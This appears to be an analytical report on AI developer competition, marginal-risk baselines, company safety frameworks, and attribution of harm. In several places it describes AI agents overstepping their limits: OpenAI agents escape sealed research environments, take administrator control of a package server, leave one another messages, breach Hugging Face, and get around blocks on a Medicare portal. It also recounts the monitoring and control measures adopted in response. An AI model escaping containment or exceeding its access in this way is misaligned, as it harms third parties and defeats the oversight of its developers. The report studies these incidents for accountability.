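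The 41% applies when the developers' errors are independent. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance would be only 10%, but each mistake would then lead all five to publish. With independent errors, each developer would have to reduce its error rate to about 2% to bring the chance down to 10%.

Consulting the others helps a developer more than trying harder alone. Suppose a release is as likely to be safe as unsafe before anyone tests it, and each developer judges correctly 90% of the time. A developer whose tests suggest the release is safe should be 90% confident that it is. If that developer then learns that four others independently reached the opposite conclusion, the odds become 729 to 1 that the release is unsafe. This works only if the others judged the release unsafe, and didn't hold back for some other reason, such as having no model ready.

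If publication needed approval from three of the five developers, the chance of a wrongful release would fall to about 0.9%. Letting any one developer veto a release would make wrongful releases rarer still, but one mistaken developer could then block a safe release. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the group would block 41% of safe releases.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's decision in February to drop its implied commitment to pause fits the race models, because the company feared that less careful rivals would set the pace. But later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down without waiting for their rivals to do the same.

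| Developer and start | What stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
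| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Better protection against theft, and better alignment |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as people intend.

None of the slowdowns stopped a whole company. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest planned run stayed on hold beyond the two-week pause, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept working on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research,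 which will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November.

OpenAI now isolates risky work more strictly from the internet and requires automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluations. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sealed environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before resuming training.

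Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, though OpenAI has had some outside checking. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. UA.News reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, that more than 100 other employees are following, and that the company has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

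The Anthropic delay itself is harder to verify. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor any evidence that training would have begun then. It also notes that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October before its stock market listing, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes Anthropic postponed something.

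*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead were three months, a six-week pause would use up half of it. But chips keep arriving during a pause. If a company's computing power triples every year, a run that starts six weeks later can use about 14% more hardware, so the company recovers part of the lost ground.

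There is little sign that one company's pause slowed the others. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's 11-day pause, though it must have prepared the release earlier. OpenAI had resumed training a month before Anthropic's delay began. Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, and OpenAI's leaders responded that day with an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports no matching delay at OpenAI.

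Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Any benefit will depend on what the company does during the wait.

Executives' statements about competitive pressure are a different kind of evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned in September that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. These executives know their companies well, but they are asking for rules that would bind their rivals. A more direct test would compare each developer's testing times before and after a rival's launch.

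The pauses are evidence against the extreme prediction that competitors will race as if there were no risk. They are weaker evidence against the milder claim that competition reduces caution, because nobody knows how long the companies would have paused with fewer rivals. OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents or new warning signs. Anthropic's pause is more interesting because no specific incident prompted it, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

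### Why rivals might make one another safer

The race models assume that a team gains nothing from safety except a lower chance of disaster. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers can also compete on safety. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

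His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, but other developers have copied some of Anthropic's practices. Eleven companies adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023. Stelling and colleagues gave most frameworks weak scores, which suggests that developers can copy a policy more easily than the work behind it.

Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading the field also speeds it up. He still believes that Anthropic's strategy can make total risk lower than it would be without the company. If four developers each pose a 1% risk and a fifth joins with the same risk, the total falls only if the newcomer's example cuts each of the others' risks by more than a quarter, to below about 0.75%. If the newcomer also makes its rivals hurry, its example has to reduce their risks further to compensate.

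Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. That seems a fair criticism of the general optimism, though the claim about recruitment is specific enough for other companies to confirm or deny.

Legal liability could restrain developers even if competition on safety doesn't. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careless developers move faster and save money but bear the risk of their carelessness themselves. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a disaster hurts everybody equally. Adding a penalty L for the team that causes the disaster changes the equilibrium for teams that know nobody's capability to:

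s = (μ(1 + L)/n + L)/(e + L), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, a penalty as large as the value of a successful AI (L = 1) raises the safety level from 0.4 to 0.9 and cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 10%. In this example, liability reduces risk far more than merging a few teams would. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability should work best for accidents and moderate misuse, and worst for catastrophes that would bankrupt the company or leave no working courts.

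Reputation has a similar weakness as an incentive for caution. One company's disaster could damage the whole industry, which gives careful developers a reason to watch the careless ones but also means that a careless developer bears only part of the damage it causes. Investors' reactions are hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced its delay, but techtrenches.dev notes that a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

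### The case against having fewer developers

The race models and the unilateralist's curse both seem to be reasons to prefer fewer developers. In the earlier example, going from five developers to one would reduce the chance of a wrongful release from 41% to 10%. A single developer would also face no pressure from rivals to hurry.

But the surviving developer might still hurry to please investors or a government, and it might not be a careful one. Pooling everyone's chips would also bring dangerous capabilities sooner, by about a year and a half in the earlier example of combined growth.

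A sole developer would have great power over everyone who depended on its models. It could set prices, decide who received the most capable systems and keep their abilities to itself. A government that controlled the developer would have the same power. The race models account for this power only through the enmity parameter. Many people might feel high enmity towards a single company or state that controlled advanced AI.

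A sole developer would also be a single point of failure, and it could not learn from competitors the way Anthropic did when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

How much these arguments matter depends on the harm. Extra providers help most against outages, but each additional developer adds another chance that someone will publish dangerous weights by mistake. The effect on loss of control depends largely on whether developers would use a lead to be more careful. Anthropic's delay is a small sign that one of them might, but it ends in January unless the company extends it.

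## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Competition can make a developer hurry and change how it measures its own risk. If a company's rivals already offer a dangerous model, the company can include that model in its baseline and conclude that its own model adds very little risk. This conclusion may be correct, but it depends on that choice of baseline.

Suppose three companies have equally capable models, any of which could help a novice make a biological weapon. The yearly chance of an attack is 1% if none of the models exists, 3% if one is available, 3.2% if two are and 3.3% if all three are. The later models add little risk because most attackers need only one.

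| Comparison | Change in yearly risk | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| One model, against a world without any of them | 1% to 3% | 2 percentage points |
| One model, against a world with both rivals' models | 3.2% to 3.3% | 0.1 percentage points |
| All three models, against a world without any of them | 1% to 3.3% | 2.3 percentage points |

The same model triples the risk in a world without its rivals and raises it by only about 3% in a world with them. Cumulative risk depends on the combined effect of all three models, which an assessor can't get by adding up the companies' own results. The increases add up to 6 points, which is far too high, if each company compares its model with a world without AI, and to 0.3 points, which is far too low, if each uses a world that already has its rivals' models.

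Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, named the two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety frameworks are inconsistent about which baseline they use. They warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each new model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

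### How ten acceptable releases add up

Suppose every developer may release a model as long as it raises the risk from the models already available by no more than 10%. Several companies then release ten models, one after another, and all ten pass because each adds only 5%. But each increase applies to a baseline that includes all the earlier ones, so the total risk after ten releases is 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63, times its original level.

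| Release | Increase over the models already available | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 27.6% |
| 10 | 5% | 62.9% |

If the companies had measured every release against the starting point, the same 10% limit would have stopped the second release. Five developers that each release a model every six months would make all ten releases in a year, and each could truthfully say that its own two had added only about 10%.

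Measurement errors compound too. If each release added 8% but the companies measured 5%, every release would still be within the limit, and the total risk would rise by 116% over ten releases. Tightening the limit wouldn't help much. To keep the total increase over ten releases within 10%, each could add no more than about 0.96%, and probably no current test could detect so small a difference. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline is more practical, because the increase testers have to detect grows over time.

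In reality some releases would lower the risk, for instance by helping defenders, so the 63% isn't a forecast.

### The companies that refer to rivals' models

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

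| Company | How rivals' models entered its framework, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI | It might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a model with high or critical capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security levels for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
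| Meta | Its critical threshold applied only if a catastrophe would not occur without the particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered how much a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considered how much a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had written general rules for loosening their safeguards because of a rival. Amazon's wording may not refer to rivals' models. Meta's threshold, read literally, would exempt two equally dangerous models, as would Anthropic's original definition of a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. Meta also weighs a model's benefits when it decides how to release it, which could lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Other companies might then cite Meta's model as a reason to weaken their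 own safeguards.

These clauses generally became broader over time. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer threatening imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could loosen them if the actions of a rival with weaker safeguards posed a serious risk to the world. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause in their original frameworks and added one in 2025, though Google DeepMind removed its most explicit sentence that September.

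### Three judgements before lowering safeguards

Of the six companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning. Anthropic argued that its own contribution would be small once a rival had passed the threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI argued that such a rival would limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues find the idea intuitively reasonable, but a company that relies on it has to establish three things:

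1. The rival's model has passed the capability threshold.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker than the company's own.
3. Lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies struggle to judge even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while still determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company knows much less about a rival's model. If it relies on the rival's publicity, it may overestimate what the model can do.

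Safeguards are harder still to compare, because developers keep some of them secret and outsiders can't see everything a developer did before release. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different techniques. If a company overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards, lowering its own safeguards will look more reasonable than it is.

If a company has an 80% chance of being right on each of the three points, and its errors are independent, it has a 51% chance of being right on all of them. Commercial pressure could lower those odds because it favours the same answer on each point. Independent evaluators with access to several developers, such as METR, could judge capabilities and safeguards more reliably than a competitor could. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. Neither arrangement would settle what counts as a "meaningful"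 increase in total risk, which OpenAI's framework does not quantify.

### When the total would stay the same

Even if the rival's model is just as capable and less protected, a company can match the rival's safeguards without raising the total risk only under certain conditions. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three:

- **Awareness.** Attackers know that the rival's model could help them.
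- **Low switching costs.** Attackers can easily start using it.
- **No complementarity.** Attackers gain nothing extra by using both companies' models together.

The brief rates the conditions on awareness and switching as questionable, because an attacker may never have heard of the more dangerous model, or may find an open-weight model harder to run than a familiar chatbot. It rates the condition on complementarity as unlikely to hold, citing experiments by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two models together completed harmful tasks that neither could reliably do alone. These ratings are judgements, and the brief has no data on how attackers choose models.

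Suppose a rival's unprotected model could help 100 would-be attackers, but only 60 of them know about it and can get it to work. The other 40 try a better-known company's chatbot, which refuses. If that company drops its safeguards, the number of attackers with effective help rises from 60 to 100, even though an equally capable model was already available.

The number of accidents depends on how many people use each product. Suppose two companies' assistants each handle 100 million conversations a day. One gives dangerous medical advice ten times in every million conversations, and the other once. Together they cause 1,100 incidents a day. If the safer company relaxes its standards to match its rival's, the total rises to 2,000, because each company's errors harm its own users. The same reasoning applies to chatbots that worsen users' delusions or assist suicide attempts. Williams and colleagues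 think that gradual harm to society could also grow as companies deploy a larger number of poorly protected models.

The companies' argument is even weaker for loss of control. If a rival's model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, a second model with an independent 1% chance raises the total to 1.99%. The second model's marginal risk is 0.99 percentage points, almost as large as its absolute risk, so the danger from the rival's model is almost no excuse for adding the second. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which could make the combined risk greater than the sum of the separate risks. That is speculative, but the near-doubling requires only independence. The main exception is the case where the first powerful system decides the outcome for everyone.

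The argument for relaxing safeguards to match a rival's is strongest when well-informed attackers can easily switch from one model to another. A company that accepts this argument for its safeguards against biological weapons would need a separate argument before relaxing its protection against accidents or loss of control.

### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. The clause about rivals was an exception to that commitment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, and made the dependence on rivals' actions part of its basic structure.

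In version 3.4, effective from July 2026, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
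|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current protections | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new types | Extend current protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers | It states no expectation |
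| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong case that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Automating AI research | Pursue security research, log all critical development work, test alignment and seek outside review | Make a strong case that covers attackers backed by leading states, company insiders and the AI systems themselves | It expects to lead the industry in risk reduction but guarantees no level of safety |

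Anthropic's recommendations for new types of weapons and for automated AI research are among its most demanding, and it doesn't say that it expects to meet them. The difference between the columns therefore partly shows how much risk Anthropic might accept because of its competitors. It also reflects technical difficulty, since nobody yet knows how to make some of these arguments convincingly.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The objection holds even if Anthropic is right about its rivals, because employees or officials who trusted the old commitment can reasonably doubt that the new one will last through the next change in the market.

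The new policy does restrict how Anthropic can use a marginal-risk argument. Its Risk Reports must always assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain:

- how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment;
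- what benefits come from keeping its models available or developing better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. This makes it harder for managers to use a competitor's behaviour as a justification without the board and the Trust knowing.

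But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is high and whether the argument played a major role. The policy sets no level of total risk at which the company must stop. A marginal-risk argument does not automatically require an outside review, though the trust can request one. The policy requires outside review only when a report omits information that a safety researcher would need and covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research.

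An appendix covers three situations in which competitors' behaviour would require more caution instead of less:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that case | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
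| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The first two commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, which is also where a marginal-risk argument is most tempting. One careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise to match the others, even if all the rest are careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't commit to it.

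The policy allows Anthropic to make a marginal-risk argument, but that doesn't show it has made one. If it had, the Risk Report for that decision would have to include the comparison with competitors, so readers can look for it there. The board's approval would be harder to check, because the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish it.

### OpenAI's conditions for adjusting safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets stricter conditions than Anthropic's old clause did. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released or developed a model with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that area only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support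 the claim that they are more protective. The clause drew criticism within a day of its publication (Fortune, 2025).

Being more protective than the weakest competitor is a low standard. Suppose five developers each block 99% of dangerous requests, and then one drops to 80%. If the others drop to 85%, they still block more than that developer, but each now answers 15% of dangerous requests instead of 1%. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should rule out such a drop, if OpenAI can assess that risk correctly.

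OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary release decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence about those companies' safeguards. The framework attaches none of the special conditions to this step, so a competitor's model could influence what the group considers sufficient without OpenAI announcing any adjustment.

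OpenAI uses older baselines for its capability thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, it asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For research automation, it compares its researchers' productivity with 2024 levels. So the same framework can use a pre-AI baseline to decide that a model is dangerous and a post-AI baseline to decide how much protection it needs. The two uses are consistent, but a reader who sees only one result could easily misunderstand it.

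OpenAI's separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons and has no clause on rivals' safeguards. But when it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The clause may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way. On 1 September OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify its Astra model's cyber capability as critical. OpenAI called for stronger safeguards in the announcement, *Path to Astra*, so its only critical classification so far has led to more protection.

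### The case for comparing with rivals

Comparing a model's risk with that of older tools is easier than measuring its absolute risk, which depends on rare events and on facts that testers can't observe. Suppose 2% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with older tools and 3% do so with a new model. If real attacks follow the same pattern, the model makes successful attacks 50% more common no matter how many people attempt them, so testers don't need to know that number. But the model would add one successful attack every ten years if ten people made an attempt each year, and ten every year if 1,000 did, so the percentage alone can't show whether the risk is acceptable.

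Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, make a similar case for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. The true results of both are often unknown or too costly to collect, so comparing the new system with the old one is more practical. A related principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

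Marginal risk comparisons work best when the new system replaces the old one. If a hospital replaces a scheduling process with an equally safe AI system, the total risk stays the same because the old process ends. But when a developer releases a model that is no more dangerous than its rivals' models, those models remain in use, so the new one can still add to the total risk.

Williams and colleagues point out that a regulator would hardly let an aviation company reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They find a closer parallel in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that others already study may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, while AI developers mostly judge themselves.

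The other argument for marginal analysis is that restraint by one company may achieve little. In the example of three equally dangerous models, withdrawing the first would lower the yearly risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the second by another 0.2, and the last by another 2. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would barely help while its rivals remain, even though withdrawing all three would lower the risk by 2.3 points. A company that withdrew would also lose revenue, and Anthropic fears that responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research.

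This is a serious argument against expecting one company to solve the problem by stopping. It is a weaker argument for relaxing safeguards, because a company can keep them while still selling its model. It would spend money and time on safeguards and lose some customers, but a reputation for safety might make up for part of that. The example also supports rules that bind all three companies, and Anthropic uses the same reasoning to call for such rules.

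### Risk creep and the boiling frog

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparisons with rivals could weaken safety across the industry. Safety could weaken suddenly, if a single developer drops its safeguards and the others follow so as not to fall behind. It could also weaken gradually, in what they call a "boiling frog" dynamic, where each company makes a small change that looks reasonable by itself and nobody notices how far the total risk has risen. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, has used the term "risk creep" for the danger that comes with marginal risk.

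The gradual version requires fewer assumptions because nobody has to act carelessly or even weaken a safeguard. In the example of ten releases, the risk could grow just because each model was slightly more capable than the last. The sudden version depends on how companies respond to a defector, and OpenAI's conditions and Anthropic's approval process could slow that response.

Open-weight models make the process hard to reverse, because they remain in every company's post-AI baseline. Including them can be sensible for security, because stealing a closed model gives a thief little if an equally capable open one is free to download. The European Union's code of practice appears to allow this comparison when developers decide how well to protect their models against theft. Williams and colleagues say it is less clear whether the code allows the comparison for other safeguards.

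None of this shows that risk creep has happened. Williams and colleagues cite no case in which a company used a competitor clause to lower its safeguards, and their brief hasn't been formally peer reviewed. The best evidence is the wording of the policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy had an emergency exception, while its 2026 policy is built around what rivals do. The company changed what it permits itself to do, which may differ from what it does.

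### What reporting both baselines would fix

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about the factors behind the risk. A company could go further and report the increase in risk against both baselines. In the example of three models, it would report that risk is 2 percentage points higher than in a world without AI and 0.1 points higher than in a world with its rivals' models. A reader could then see that the small figure depended on other companies' models being available.

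Publishing both figures would also expose gradual growth in risk. After ten releases that each raised risk by 5%, the latest company would report a 5% increase over existing models but a 63% increase over the original starting point, provided the second comparison covered all the models released since. If it covered only the company's own model, the accumulation could remain hidden. A regulator should therefore ask for a third figure, which compares the world with all available models to the world with none.

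Individual companies know too little about their rivals' models to estimate that third figure well. Adding up the companies' own figures wouldn't produce it either, as the example of three models shows. Someone with access to several developers would have to estimate the joint effect directly.

The companies would need a common pre-AI baseline as well. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical weapons, whereas Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 for its threshold on new types of weapons. Any help that AI became able to give between those dates counts towards OpenAI's figure but not Anthropic's.

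A fixed baseline also becomes harder to test against over time. Testers will struggle to find people who aren't used to working with AI, or search engines without AI features. And if laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023, a direct comparison between that year and today would overstate how much risk AI has added. It would be more accurate to compare today's world with a hypothetical version that has only 2023's AI, but nobody can observe that version.

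Reporting doesn't require anyone to act on the results. Alaga and Chen also recommend that developers prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Companies could agree in advance on a level of aggregate risk at which all of them would strengthen their safeguards, so that no company would have to move first. That level would have to be low enough to leave time to respond, because stronger safeguards on new models don't reduce the risk from dangerous open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

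## Attributing harm and risk to one developer

Even a reliable figure for the total risk wouldn't show how much of it one developer should answer for. An assessor would also need to know whose system acted, whose conduct caused the harm, and how to divide the responsibility. These are separate questions because a developer's model may do damage partly through somebody else's carelessness, and several developers may together cause a harm that would still have happened if any one of them had not contributed.

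In two incidents in 2026, investigators established whose system had acted, but only with the developer's help. The methods for answering the other two questions come mostly from law, climate science and finance.

### Whose system acted

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform, where developers share AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. The agents were taking a test in which they had to find and exploit software flaws, and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure, so no outside contractor was involved, unlike in the incidents at Irregular.

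Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by a system of autonomous AI agents and mentions a log of more than 17,000 events. The company couldn't tell which model had powered the agents, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight one. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

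The technical report that OpenAI published in August explains how the two companies made the connection. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. This activity wasn't part of the attack on Hugging Face, but it led investigators to an account on an outside service where agents had been storing files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company. Three things matched:

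- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the intrusion.
- The name of an OpenAI server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same outside storage account had appeared there too.

OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the companies' first accounts differed materially. OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's August report reconciles the two accounts by explaining that the agents used both leaked credentials and flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets. Both companies also corrected other details and dated their corrections. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such corrections would be a failure of public reporting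 only if they were made silently. Early accounts are still a poor basis for assigning blame.

Identification took much longer in the Australian case because the victim didn't notice the breach. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got around blocks on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI discovered this in a review it began after the Hugging Face breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which show that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for the portal at an inbox for tips from the public, and staff saw the message about 36 hours later.

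| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim discloses or learns of it | Discloses it on 16 July | Learns of it from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI links it to its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns that OpenAI was responsible | 21 July | 24 September |
| Time from first intrusion to notification | 9 days | 84 days |

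Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's disclosure framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that developers covered by the relevant part of the EU's AI Act must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency after recording the breach. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it is better to share even partial information.

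The evidence in the Medicare case came mainly from OpenAI's own records. The agency's testers confirmed that the portal had the flaw OpenAI described, and its staff checked their logs against OpenAI's account. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might not have become known without the email. OpenAI has now warned more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 chips and costs over $500,000 a day.

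Few smaller developers would have the resources for such a search, and someone running an open-weight model privately may keep no logs. A count of known incidents could therefore make the developer that searches hardest seem the most dangerous. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites, which is reassuring only to the extent that its search was thorough.

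Outside investigators also depend on the developer's cooperation. The evidence in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came from six days of work on OpenAI's premises. METR wants independent investigators to examine which models took part in an incident, which safeguards were active, and whether the behaviour originated in particular training runs. It told The Decoder that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

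### Whose conduct caused the harm

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, in which they ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. OpenAI clearly meets it in the Hugging Face case, since the attack came from a test OpenAI chose to run. But other parties may meet it too. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a software package server made by JFrog. They got into Hugging Face with credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and then exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. If any one of these had been missing, the attack might have failed.

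To narrow the list, courts also ask who acted carelessly and who could have foreseen the harm. On those points the evidence against OpenAI is stronger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out. OpenAI's own chronology includes these:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission.
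- On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to a cyber test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the Artifactory server.
- On 7 July, after some repairs, the cyber tests resumed. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face's chief executive also accepts that there was no malicious intent, but that doesn't excuse carelessness.

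The Australian government's investigation will cover OpenAI's failings and why the government's own systems didn't detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Better detection might have shortened the delay, but the agent that broke in would still have been OpenAI's.

### When everybody can say it would have happened anyway

Several factors in the Hugging Face case count as causes under the but-for test. When harm is overdetermined, no contributor counts as a cause under the test, because the harm would still have happened if any one of them had been absent.

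Suppose developers A, B and C each release a model, and criminals can do damage worth 100 with either A's model alone or B's and C's together. The damage happens. If A had not released its model, the criminals would have used B's and C's, and if B or C had not released theirs, the criminals would have used A's. Removing any one developer would not have changed the damage, so the but-for effect of each is zero, and by that measure none of them caused it.

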